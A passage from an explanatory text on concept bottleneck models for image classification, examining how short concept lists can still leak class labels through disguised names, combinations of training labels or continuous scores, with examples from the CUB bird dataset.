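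A model that separates classes its concepts can't distinguish is also suspicious. Park's model put Brewer's blackbird, the American crow, the shiny cowbird and several other uniformly black birds into one group, because their annotated attributes are nearly identical. If a bottleneck separated these birds using only phrases like "glossy black feathers", it would have to be using information beyond what the phrases mean.

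### What a list shorter than the number of classes rules out

Giving each of N classes an exclusive concept takes at least N concepts. A list of 32 phrases for 200 bird species therefore can't contain a disguised name for every species, and at least 168 species have no concept of their own. The list can still include a few disguised names, such as the phrase about male mallards on Yan and colleagues' list.

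A short list can still encode the class through combinations of shared concepts. Suppose the classes are the three animals above plus cows, and the only concepts are "hooves", assigned to zebras and cows, and "tail", assigned to horses and cows. All four animals have hooves and tails, but under the labelling rule of VLG-CBM or Partially Shared CBM, each class still gets a different combination of training labels.

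| Class | Hooves: training label | Tail: training label |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra | 1 | 0 |
| Cow | 1 | 1 |

Two concepts thus identify four classes, although the true traits can't separate any of them. Eight concepts could likewise give each of 200 species its own combination. A language model's incomplete feature lists can create parts of such a code by accident.

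Continuous scores can leak label information without combinations of concepts, as the digit experiments of Mahinpei and colleagues showed. In Makonnen and colleagues' artificial data, estimated leakage was generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. They suggest that a narrower bottleneck may allow more leakage, though it may also make the estimates less accurate.

A short list makes the problem easier to find. Checking how each of 32 concepts behaves on each of 200 species means looking at 6,400 combinations, which a small team could do with a few photographs for each. LaBo's default list for CUB has 10,000 concepts, which would require checking two million combinations.
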